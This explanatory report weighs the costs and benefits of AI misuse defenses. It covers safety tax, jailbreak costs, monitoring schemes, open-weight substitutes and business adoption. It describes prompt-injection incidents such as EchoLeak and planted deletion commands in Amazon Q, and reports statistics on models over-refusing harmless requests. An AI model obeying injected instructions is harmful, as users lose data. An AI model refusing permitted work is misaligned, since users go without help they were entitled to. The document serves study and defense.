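Training on the short refusal examples made s1.1-32B almost harmless, but it also cut the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before its reasoning training. Training on the examples with long reasoning lowered the score only to 56.3%, but the model gave many more harmful answers than it did after training on the short refusals. Huang and colleagues call this drop in performance the safety tax.

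Their experiment is probably close to a worst case, because the final training consisted only of harmful questions. DeepSeek's account of its own model, which they quote, describes a final round of training on harmlessness and reasoning together. The drop in scores also varied with the training examples. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on the science test after training on the long examples, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written them in a similar style. But its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

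Researchers have since looked for ways to make models safer without weakening their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using better examples of reasoning about safety and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and trains with rewards that a program can verify. The goal is for the model to reason at least as well after safety training as before.

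In non-reasoning models, defenses can lower or raise accuracy. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested seven defenses on seven older models in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, using 570 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Two defenses that add text to the user's prompt cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2% or 3%. Two such defenses raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to 82%, apparently because the extra text led it to reason at greater length.

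Some of these changes have little to do with ability. Mai and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it ignored the required format. The score of one version of Mistral rose from 18% to 50% after training meant to make it forget harmful knowledge, but when they inspected its answers, they found that it had mainly learned to follow the format. A laboratory looking for technical spillover could easily mistake the higher score for a gain in intelligence.

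CaMeL reduces the number of tasks that models complete. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack but cut the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 63.5% to 30.0% on harmless office, banking and travel tasks. The loss is smaller for stronger models. On industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

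Most failures occur because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. If an email reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer, since their programs have to cover many possible screens. In the study by Foerster and colleagues, these programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for simpler agents, and the computer-operating agents still kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

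A loss of 13 points could mean that the retailer's employees have to finish 13 more of every 100 tasks themselves. That may be acceptable for an agent that issues refunds, but it may be a waste of money for one that only sorts mail.

### Harmless requests that the system blocks

*OR-Bench* (2024) illustrates false refusals with a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for and gets no answer. *XSTest* (2023) attributes many false refusals to models overreacting to particular words. One version of Llama 2 called a question about how to blow up a balloon meaningless and did not answer it.

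Defenses can make models refuse many more harmless requests. Mai and colleagues tested defenses on 500 harmless or debatable requests, such as how to kill a mosquito. Adding a safety text to each prompt raised refusals from 9% to 22% for GPT-4 and from 8% to 38% for GPT-3.5. Llama 3 already resisted most of the jailbreaks they tried. After one form of safety training, it refused 95% of the 500 requests, up from 19%, and became very slightly easier to jailbreak. A filter that looks for gibberish caused no extra refusals, but it stopped no attacks, because modern jailbreaks are usually readable.

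Newer models still refuse harmless requests. In 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 a set of 97 harmless agent tasks, and it refused 52. They suspect the model associated the tasks with attacks because the tasks came from a well-known prompt injection test. Benchmarks of this kind also collect unusually difficult cases, so refusal rates on them can be hundreds of times higher than the 0.05% Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic.

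When almost all requests are harmless, even a classifier that rarely blocks harmless requests by mistake can block far more of them than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and blocks about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 43 is harmful. If the rate of wrongly blocked requests falls to 0.05% and the classifier still stops 95 harmful requests, it blocks about 500 harmless ones, and about one blocked request in six is harmful.

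The general formulas are

harmful requests stopped = N × h × d

harmless requests blocked = N × (1 − h) × f,

where N is the number of requests, h is the harmful share, d is the detection rate and f is the false refusal rate. Since f does not appear in the first formula, lowering it at a fixed detection rate adds no protection. It spares about 3,500 people a pointless refusal in this example, which makes the product more pleasant to use and easier to sell. If the developer would have run the classifier anyway, this research has a deployment effect and prevents no additional misuse.

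The 95 stopped requests would not necessarily have led to harm, and some of the people who made them will try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can respond by watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier.

Developers can also change the detection rate by choosing the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A better classifier can then catch more jailbreaks within the same limits. For example, a developer might keep the false refusal rate at 0.4% and use the improvement to raise the detection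 rate to 99%. The system would then stop 99 harmful requests instead of 95, and about 4,000 harmless users would still get a refusal.

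## How much misuse the defenses prevent

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone do damage and that person can't get the same help elsewhere. Jailbreak tests don't measure who is attacking or what other tools they have, so a safety classifier could stop nearly every jailbreak in a test and still prevent very little harm.

### The case for robustness as protection

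In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued in an online post that research on adversarial robustness could help prevent a catastrophe. He considered cyberattacks, political persuasion and biological weapons plausible causes, and found biological terrorism the most convincing. Developers had trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks still worked. Researchers had not solved the underlying problem after ten years and thousands of papers, so he did not expect a quick solution. Some methods had made models more robust, though, and he thought research on more realistic attacks could lead to more progress.

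One of O'Gara's examples was a class at MIT in which undergraduates jailbroke chatbots. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. O'Gara conceded that the models of the time lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine, but he worried about later models. He also argued that a defense doesn't have to stop everyone, since most people can't invent a new attack and may give up if the known ones fail.

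O'Gara stated two assumptions. The first is that closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, are more dangerous than open-weight ones. This matters because jailbreak defenses don't prevent misuse of a model that someone has downloaded and retrained. The second is that attackers can send requests to the closed models. If developers kept their best models secret, jailbreak defenses would have much less misuse to prevent. He expected both assumptions to hold for the next few years.

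### Protection without robust models

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) replied to O'Gara that a developer could manage these risks with models no more robust than GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. He first wrote the reply as a comment under O'Gara's post, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later published it on its blog.

For biology, the developer would first remove material on virology and related subjects from the training data and check that the resulting model could provide little information about them. Scientists who needed that information could use a separate model after showing a passport, perhaps at five times the usual price. Several models would monitor exchanges for signs of weapons work or jailbreaking. Some would receive only part of each exchange, making it harder to evade all of them at once. Human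 experts would read the most suspicious 1% or so of exchanges. The developer would ban anyone caught and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

The monitors could be quite unreliable, because an attacker would need many answers. If they flag each dangerous request with probability q, and the attacker needs n answers, then

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Greenblatt supposes that q is 5% and n is 100, which gives 99.4%. In his example, the monitors also flag 0.1% of harmless requests, few enough for people to check. Because the developer bans anyone it catches, an attacker can't simply keep trying until something works.

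The result depends heavily on n, the number of requests. The chance of catching an attacker is 79% over 30 requests and 40% over 10. Greenblatt acknowledges that 30 or fewer might be enough for an attacker who only needs a few very good ideas, though he doubts that such help would matter much. The formula also assumes that each request carries an independent risk of detection, but a jailbreak that fools the monitors once may fool them every time. Greenblatt hopes that attackers could not find such a jailbreak if each failed attempt might get them banned. He proposed testing this with expert teams, who could practice on imitations of the system built from open-weight models.

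Even a defense that stopped 99.4% of attackers would let about one in 170 through. If the developer's reports led to more than three open FBI investigations, Greenblatt would want the developer to either shut down the biology model or make the monitoring much more reliable.

Cybercrime leaves more room for error. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that isn't far better than them would mainly make their work cheaper. Greenblatt guesses that a developer could keep the damage under $100 million by keeping criminal requests under about 100,000, whereas a few hundred answers might be too many in biology. But he doubts that a developer could keep hacking ability out of its main model, and the developer might not be able to check every user's identity.

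O'Gara answered that the plan still relies on automated monitors, so weak ones would make it more expensive or less effective. If a subscriber pays $20 and sends 300 messages a month, and a person spends 15 seconds reading each message, reading them all would cost $6.25 to $18.75 at wages of $5 to $15 an hour. A monitor that could reliably dismiss 99% of messages as safe would cut that cost by 99%. Greenblatt agreed that more robustness would help considerably, but did not agree that it was necessary.

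Nobody had publicly tested such a plan at the time. Anthropic's staged classifiers now work similarly, and the company needed several rounds of robustness research to make them cheap and reliable enough. This supports O'Gara's point about cost.

Greenblatt also commented that substantial harm from misuse would be a huge threat to an AI company's commercial success, so a company that wants to keep its power should invest heavily in preventing it. If he is right, companies would pay for much of this protection even if outside researchers didn't help, and researchers who do help are also protecting the companies' revenue. The incentive is probably strongest for disasters that investigators could trace to one company's model, and much weaker for everyday fraud.

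### Calculating the harm prevented

The harm that a defense prevents in a year can be written

harm prevented = A × b × u × s.

A is the number of serious attempts to misuse the model, and b is the share of them that the defense blocks. The uplift, u, is the expected damage the model would add per attempt, beyond what an attacker could do with other available tools. The share of blocked attackers who find no substitute is s. To avoid counting substitutes twice, u should be measured against tools such as a search engine, and s should account for rival AI models.

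Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to use a model to plan a major cyberattack, and a defense blocks 90% of them. A successful attack causes $10 million of damage, and the model would raise a group's chance of success from 2% to 5%. The uplift is then 3% of $10 million, or $300,000. If 30% of the blocked groups find no substitute, the harm prevented is

200 × 0.9 × $300,000 × 0.3 = $16.2 million a year.

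Blocking 99% of the groups instead of 90% would prevent only $1.6 million more harm. Blocking 90% would prevent $54 million of harm if none of the blocked groups could find a substitute, and no harm if all of them could.

For a piece of research rather than a whole defense, b should be the increase in the share of groups blocked. If existing safeguards stop 80% of the groups and new research raises this to 90%, the research prevents $1.8 million of harm a year. The more misuse a developer can block with identity checks and bans, as Greenblatt proposes, the less robustness research can add.

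The number of serious attempts is the hardest term to observe. A developer's count of banned accounts leaves out every attacker the monitors missed, and it probably includes students, novelists and security testers who meant no harm. The number also differs greatly by type of attack. Greenblatt's biological scenario involves a small team without top experts, like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, so there may be very few attempts in a decade, each of which could do enormous damage. Cybercrime has many more attackers, and a model may add only a little to what each one can do.

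### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The British government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its own experts attack them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and the jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

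Defenses are much weaker outside biology. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives a jailbreaking time of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Getting help with hacking may have become harder since then. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies and his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

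Protection varies just as widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading closed models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, and Grok cost only $24 in its weakest area.

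These differences seem to come from deliberate work on defenses. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a test of science knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them.

These figures don't establish b, which depends on how many attackers would quit before spending 7 hours or $14,000. A novice would probably need far longer than the institute's experts, but a well-funded criminal group could easily afford $14,000. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find, the next attacker may need only 10 minutes to copy it, unless the developer fixes the weakness first.

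Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to b by measuring how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate in November 2026 was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, about 50 independent tries on the first model, or 12 on the second, would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success, unless the developer banned the attacker first. Greenblatt expects a weapon builder to need a long series of reliable answers, and one success falls well short of that.

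### What a model adds to an attacker's abilities

The UK AI Security Institute measured uplift in biology by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. Some could use leading AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The institute scored the instructions on a ten-point scale and checked a selection in a laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

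Odds are not the same as probability, so the success rate with AI depends on the rate in the internet group. If 10% of that group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 34% with AI, but if only 1% did, the rate with AI would be 4.5%. The participants also only had to write instructions, whereas someone building a weapon has to obtain materials, carry out the work and correct mistakes. In separate studies, the institute found that novices with access to a language model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not prove that using the model more helped, because more determined people may also ask more questions.

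Greenblatt was not convinced that AI assistance makes a biological attack with over 100 million deaths much more likely. He thought that the need for physical trial and error, and the scarcity of competent people who want to kill on that scale, might remain obstacles. He added that many people who know more about the subject than he does consider the risk large. The institute's results concern knowledge and laboratory skill, and can't show how many capable people would want to carry out such an attack.

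Most evidence on hacking concerns what models can do alone. According to the institute, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Calculating uplift from this would also require knowing what the same attacks would cost a skilled person without AI.

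O'Gara was not convinced that AI favors attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses. If he is right, u could be small for hacking even when a model is very good at it.

The AI industry has started to judge jailbreaks by more than their success rates. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating them by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A jailbreak that unlocks only facts from a school textbook would presumably get a low capability rating, however reliably it worked.

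### Open-weight models as substitutes

Someone blocked by a closed model can turn to an open-weight one. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, against requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but when jailbroken it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had worked on the previous version of the model.

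A newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did no better. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack, according to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, so users would barely need a jailbreak. Developers also can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

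Price is not much of an obstacle to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a long simulated attack on a company network. At advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An open-weight model is a full substitute for a closed one only if it is as capable. Several groups have estimated the gap in capability by comparing the release dates of open-weight models with those of closed models that performed about as well. They include Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*; and CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models.

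| Source of estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |

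The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. The British institute found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on the long simulated attack, where the network had no defenders trying to stop it. The figures for October may be less exact than they look, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

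O'Gara's assumption that closed models are more dangerous therefore still holds in cybersecurity, but open-weight models are only several months behind. A jailbreak defense on the newest closed model can keep attackers from using abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. It offers little protection against what GLM-5.3 can already do, except when attackers are too inexperienced or impatient to switch. Attackers who do switch to a weaker model may still be less likely to succeed. If the closed model would have added three percentage points to a group's chance of success and the open-weight model adds two, the defense has removed a third of the uplift.

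These cyber estimates may not apply to biology, and the British institute cautions against extending its own results to other abilities. Attackers can also switch to another closed model. If jailbreaking a competitor's capable model costs under $300, a developer that raises the cost of jailbreaking its own model to $14,000 may mostly be sending determined attackers to the competitor. The defense would prevent much more harm if the competitor adopted it too.

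### What society can do with a delay

If open-weight models catch up after L months, and every attacker can then use them, a defense holds back the harm for only that long. With a attempts a month, and no good substitute until then,

harm held back = a × b × u × L.

In the example of the 200 criminal groups, a six-month gap gives 100 attempts × 0.9 × $300,000, or $27 million for each new ability. Some of those attacks will never happen because the group breaks up or the police catch it, and others will happen later with an open-weight model.

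Jailbreak defenses do not affect how quickly open-weight models improve, so they can't lengthen L. But without them, attackers could use each new ability on the day it appeared in a closed model. As long as the gap lasts and the defenses hold, attackers stay several months behind the best models, while defenders can use those models immediately.

The UK AI Security Institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", and its value depends on how people use it. In cybersecurity, they can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The Firefox experiment shows how easily they can waste this time. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, and users remain exposed until they receive the update, so software makers would need to both write and deliver updates faster.

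*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that this window has practically closed. Uren was writing in June about a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He interprets the warning to mean that the agencies believe governments and companies can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. The October scores on Epoch AI's cyber index suggest that he was somewhat early. GLM-5.3 scored 160, still below the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview, the closed April model named in his title. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

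In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that access restrictions may have a place but rejects making it the main goal to keep dangerous models out of reach indefinitely, especially beyond a couple of years. On that view, jailbreak defenses are worth having if society uses the delay to prepare for attackers with the same abilities.

A six-month delay probably helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw and update millions of computers within days, but vaccine factories, disease surveillance and laws on screening DNA orders take years to put in place. A longer delay would require keeping the dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models as well. The British institute reports early evidence that developers can do this by removing harmful material from the training data while preserving harmless abilities, though it is unclear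 how precise and effective the method is in practice.

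## Whether attacks hold back business adoption

If businesses are holding back from AI because they fear attacks, a defense could increase AI sales a lot even if it prevented little misuse. Many businesses say in surveys that they worry about security. But "security" usually covers much more than attacks on models, and many of the worried firms already buy AI.

### Which attacks a buyer would pay to stop

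A jailbreak requires a hostile user, and most AI in business has few hostile users. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey of British financial firms, whose most common agents were productivity and coding tools. Only 16% of the firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to. An employee could jailbreak the company's coding assistant, but this would do the company little harm.

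Resistance to jailbreaks therefore matters mainly to businesses that offer chatbots to the public, and even for them a jailbreak usually causes only embarrassment. In January 2024 a customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. Screenshots spread widely, and DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

Prompt injection also threatens internal tools that read emails or web pages. Whether the buyer's likely loss is large enough to stop a purchase depends on the task. The value of giving one task to an agent can be written

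net value = v − q × s × L,

where v is the saving on the task, q is the chance that the task involves an attack, s is the attack success rate, and L is the loss from a successful attack.

Suppose the retailer's assistant saves $2 on each email it handles. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack, 10% of attacks succeed, and a success costs $5,000, the expected loss is 5 cents per email. The retailer would buy the assistant, and a better defense would hardly change its value. Now suppose a bank's agent also saves $2 per payment, but one payment in 1,000 involves an attack and a success costs $100,000. The expected loss is $10 per payment, so the bank would not buy the agent. A defense that cut the success rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the expected loss to $1 and make the agent worth buying.

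The bank could instead have an employee approve each payment. If this costs $1 per payment and catches nearly every attack, the bank already gains about $1 per payment with the weak model. The stronger defense then adds nothing until the attack success rate falls below 1%. Robustness research has the largest effect on sales where attacks cause large losses and human approval is too slow or expensive.

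### What official surveys count as security

The best official evidence that security limits adoption comes from finance. DIGIT's figures are from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another British financial regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions. Forty percent of respondents reported that information security and operational resilience were a major constraint on using other companies' AI, and 34% cited limited transparency about how those systems work.

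The 40% figure covers both hacking and outages, since operational resilience means keeping services running. A bank that feared its supplier's servers might fail would have given the same answer as one that feared prompt injection. Firms have also come to rely more on outside suppliers despite the constraint. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those they considered highly material, up from 35%. AI was in use at 86% of the firms, compared with 75% in 2024, although different firms took part in the two surveys.

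DIGIT reports that 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals or others exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe. Some of that risk may come from people who use AI to attack banks, which a bank faces whether or not it buys AI itself.

In the 2024 survey, firms ranked data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint, followed by rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which concerns the treatment of customers (Lewis Silkin, a law firm, 2024). These are compliance burdens, and a model that resisted every attack would still have to handle personal data lawfully. The constraints evidently left room for growth, because the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms already used AI and another 10% planned to start within three years.

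Outside finance, a more basic obstacle is that many businesses see no use for AI. *AI Adoption Research*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), reports on 3,500 phone interviews in early 2025 with private businesses that had at least five employees. Only 16% used AI. When asked what had prevented adoption, 71% said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked skills. Another 28% cited unclear regulation, 23% cost and 22% ethical concerns. The published list of obstacles does not include security.

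Of the 700 businesses in the sample that already used AI, 2% said concerns about confidentiality or data protection were hindering wider use, while 54% cited a lack of skills. The 2% is probably too low, since it may count only people who raised the subject themselves. In 100 longer interviews, data security and the accuracy of the output were the two most common challenges in deploying AI safely. Businesses feared that somebody might mishandle their data, sell it or access it without permission. Most said these concerns had not prevented or delayed their use of AI.

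The results look very different in polls that name security. In a YouGov poll, 49% of small firms with no plans to use AI cited data privacy and security, while 30% said they didn't see the value. In another YouGov poll of small British firms, 51% named data security and privacy as a barrier, and 65% named reliability and accuracy. These polls covered different groups of businesses, but much of the gap between 2% and about 50% must come from how the pollsters asked the question.

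Official statistics elsewhere have the same limitation. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks businesses that considered AI why they don't use it. The possible answers include fear of violating data protection and privacy, but not attacks on the model. The most common answer has been a lack of expertise. Economists at the US Census Bureau reported in 2024 that the main reason American firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. In data from Britain's Office for National Statistics, which The Next Web reported in 2026, 41% of businesses had no barriers to adoption.

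| Survey | Respondents | What "security" covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | British financial firms | Information security and operational resilience, for third-party AI | Major constraint for 40% |
| DSIT, main question | British businesses with 5 or more staff | No separate entry | No use identified 71%, limited skills 60% |
| DSIT, businesses using AI | 700 of the same businesses | Confidentiality and data protection | Hinders wider use for 2% |
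| YouGov, non-users | Small firms with no plans to use AI | Data privacy and security | 49% |
| YouGov, software users | Small British firms | Data security and privacy | 51%, behind reliability at 65% |

Surveys by companies that sell related products also find a lot of worry, though they are better treated as leads than as evidence. *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 850 executives for a data management company, in which 67% of organizations struggled with data security and access controls for AI. Access controls determine which records a person or program may see, and a business would need them even if nobody attacked its models. *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another company's survey, in which 82% of small-business owners had met barriers to investing in AI.

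None of these surveys measures how many businesses would buy more AI if models were harder to attack. The 40% figure from finance is the closest, but it is probably too high because it includes firms worried about outages or ordinary data breaches.

### Why agents get so little authority

Security may have more effect on what businesses let AI do than on whether they buy it. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given them broad autonomy. Agents could act within fixed rules at 46% of firms and needed human approval for certain actions at 22%. No more than 9% of firms let agents make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year.

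If prompt injection is the reason for this caution, a reliable defense could open a large market. But there are other possible reasons, and trading shows that they can matter. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Financial Times report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself. The article describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs manipulated prices without communicating, by repeatedly reacting to one another. Programs that follow similar signals might also all sell at once, and a supplier's faulty update could make several firms miscalculate their risks at the same time.

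None of these problems requires an attacker. A trading program that reads only prices gives an attacker few places to hide instructions, yet a person still makes the decision. An agent that reads customers' emails before making payments is much more exposed, so there is a stronger case that prompt injection holds back adoption of such agents.

The Bank of England (2026) asked firms about such constraints at three roundtables in late 2025, one with smaller and domestic banks, one with banks large enough to matter to the whole financial system, and one with insurers. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) attributes slow deployment to cautious risk departments and to traditional methods of checking that models work as intended before use. A cautious risk department might approve an agent sooner if the supplier could show that it resists attacks well, but the department would still need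 evidence about ordinary mistakes.

The wider British survey also suggests that agents are harder to introduce than chatbots. Only 7% of the businesses using AI had agents. Among businesses that used or planned to use agents, 32% reported significant obstacles, compared with 18% for text-generating tools. DSIT does not say how much of the difference comes from security.

### What happened after incidents

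The best-known prompt injection flaw in office software is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with genuine company files. Copilot would then follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web link that the employee's computer would load automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

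Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Sales might have been higher without EchoLeak, but businesses didn't abandon the product. The episode was only a mild test of whether security flaws deter businesses, because nobody was known to have lost any data.

Amazon had a similar case in July 2025, when someone slipped instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into a public release of its coding assistant, Amazon Q. Amazon withdrew the release and said no customer resources had been harmed. A theft that cost a large bank a substantial sum could affect buyers much more than either of these cases.

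Employers have banned AI products, but often for reasons other than adversarial attacks. Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023 after employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that Microsoft employees could not use DeepSeek's app because of concerns about propaganda and data stored in China. At the time, Microsoft was offering one of DeepSeek's models to its cloud customers, who could run it without sending data to DeepSeek. The model was still vulnerable to jailbreaks when run this way.

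A clearer case of attacks holding back adoption came in December 2025, when the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being, partly because of prompt injection. Many large companies pay for Gartner's advice, but the recommendation alone does not show how many followed it.

### Browser agents on sale before the problem was solved

An AI browser can read a page and then click, type and send messages while logged in to the user's accounts, so a malicious page can do a lot of damage. Anthropic delayed a wide release of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, because of this risk. In August 2025 it offered the agent to only 1,000 subscribers and blocked it from some kinds of website, including financial services. In Anthropic's tests, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

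That November, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% with a newer model and better safeguards, and opened the agent to everyone on its most expensive individual plans. It added the cheaper paid plans in December. The tests differed, so the two sets of rates are not strictly comparable, but the order of events fits the premise well, since Anthropic limited a product because of attacks, improved the defense and then sold it more widely. The delay lasted a few months and affected one feature of a subscription that people were already buying.

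Competitors went ahead with AI browsers despite the risk of prompt injection. Perplexity made its Comet browser free to everyone in October 2025, about two months after researchers at the rival browser maker Brave had shown that hidden text on a web page could direct it. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser the same month, and its head of information security publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In December OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In early 2026 the company gave business customers an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts browsing and some other features that an attacker could use to extract data.

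An optional mode lets a cautious bank buy the product with fewer features while other customers get the full version. Weak robustness limits what the bank can do with the product, which may lower the price it will pay or the number of seats it wants, but the developer still makes a sale.

### How suppliers sell robustness

AI developers evidently think that robustness helps win customers. In *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a brochure for businesses from the period of Claude 3.5, Anthropic presents Claude as more resistant to jailbreaks than other leading models. The company promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines", and describes safety work as a way to "remove barriers to AI adoption". This is close to the critic's first premise, though it comes from a company that would benefit if the premise were true.

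The brochure's examples are less specific. DoorDash built an AI contact center in eight weeks and, according to Anthropic, halved its development time partly because Claude can reduce invented answers, resist prompt injection and detect abusive language. This doesn't show how much the resistance to prompt injection contributed. An executive at nCino, a banking software company, says the company asked potential suppliers about trust and security early on and thought Anthropic was ahead. But he also praises the model's performance, so robustness may have put Anthropic on the shortlist without deciding the purchase.

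In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, a Fortune article, Nolan (2025) writes that Anthropic's Claude had become popular with businesses partly because of its reputation for stronger safety controls. OpenAI had just released two free classifiers that apply a company's written policy to requests and answers. They could stop a customer service chatbot from being rude or from revealing how the company decides on refunds. Some people suspected that OpenAI released them to weaken Anthropic's advantage. Nolan cites the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models in mid-2025 and OpenAI 25%.

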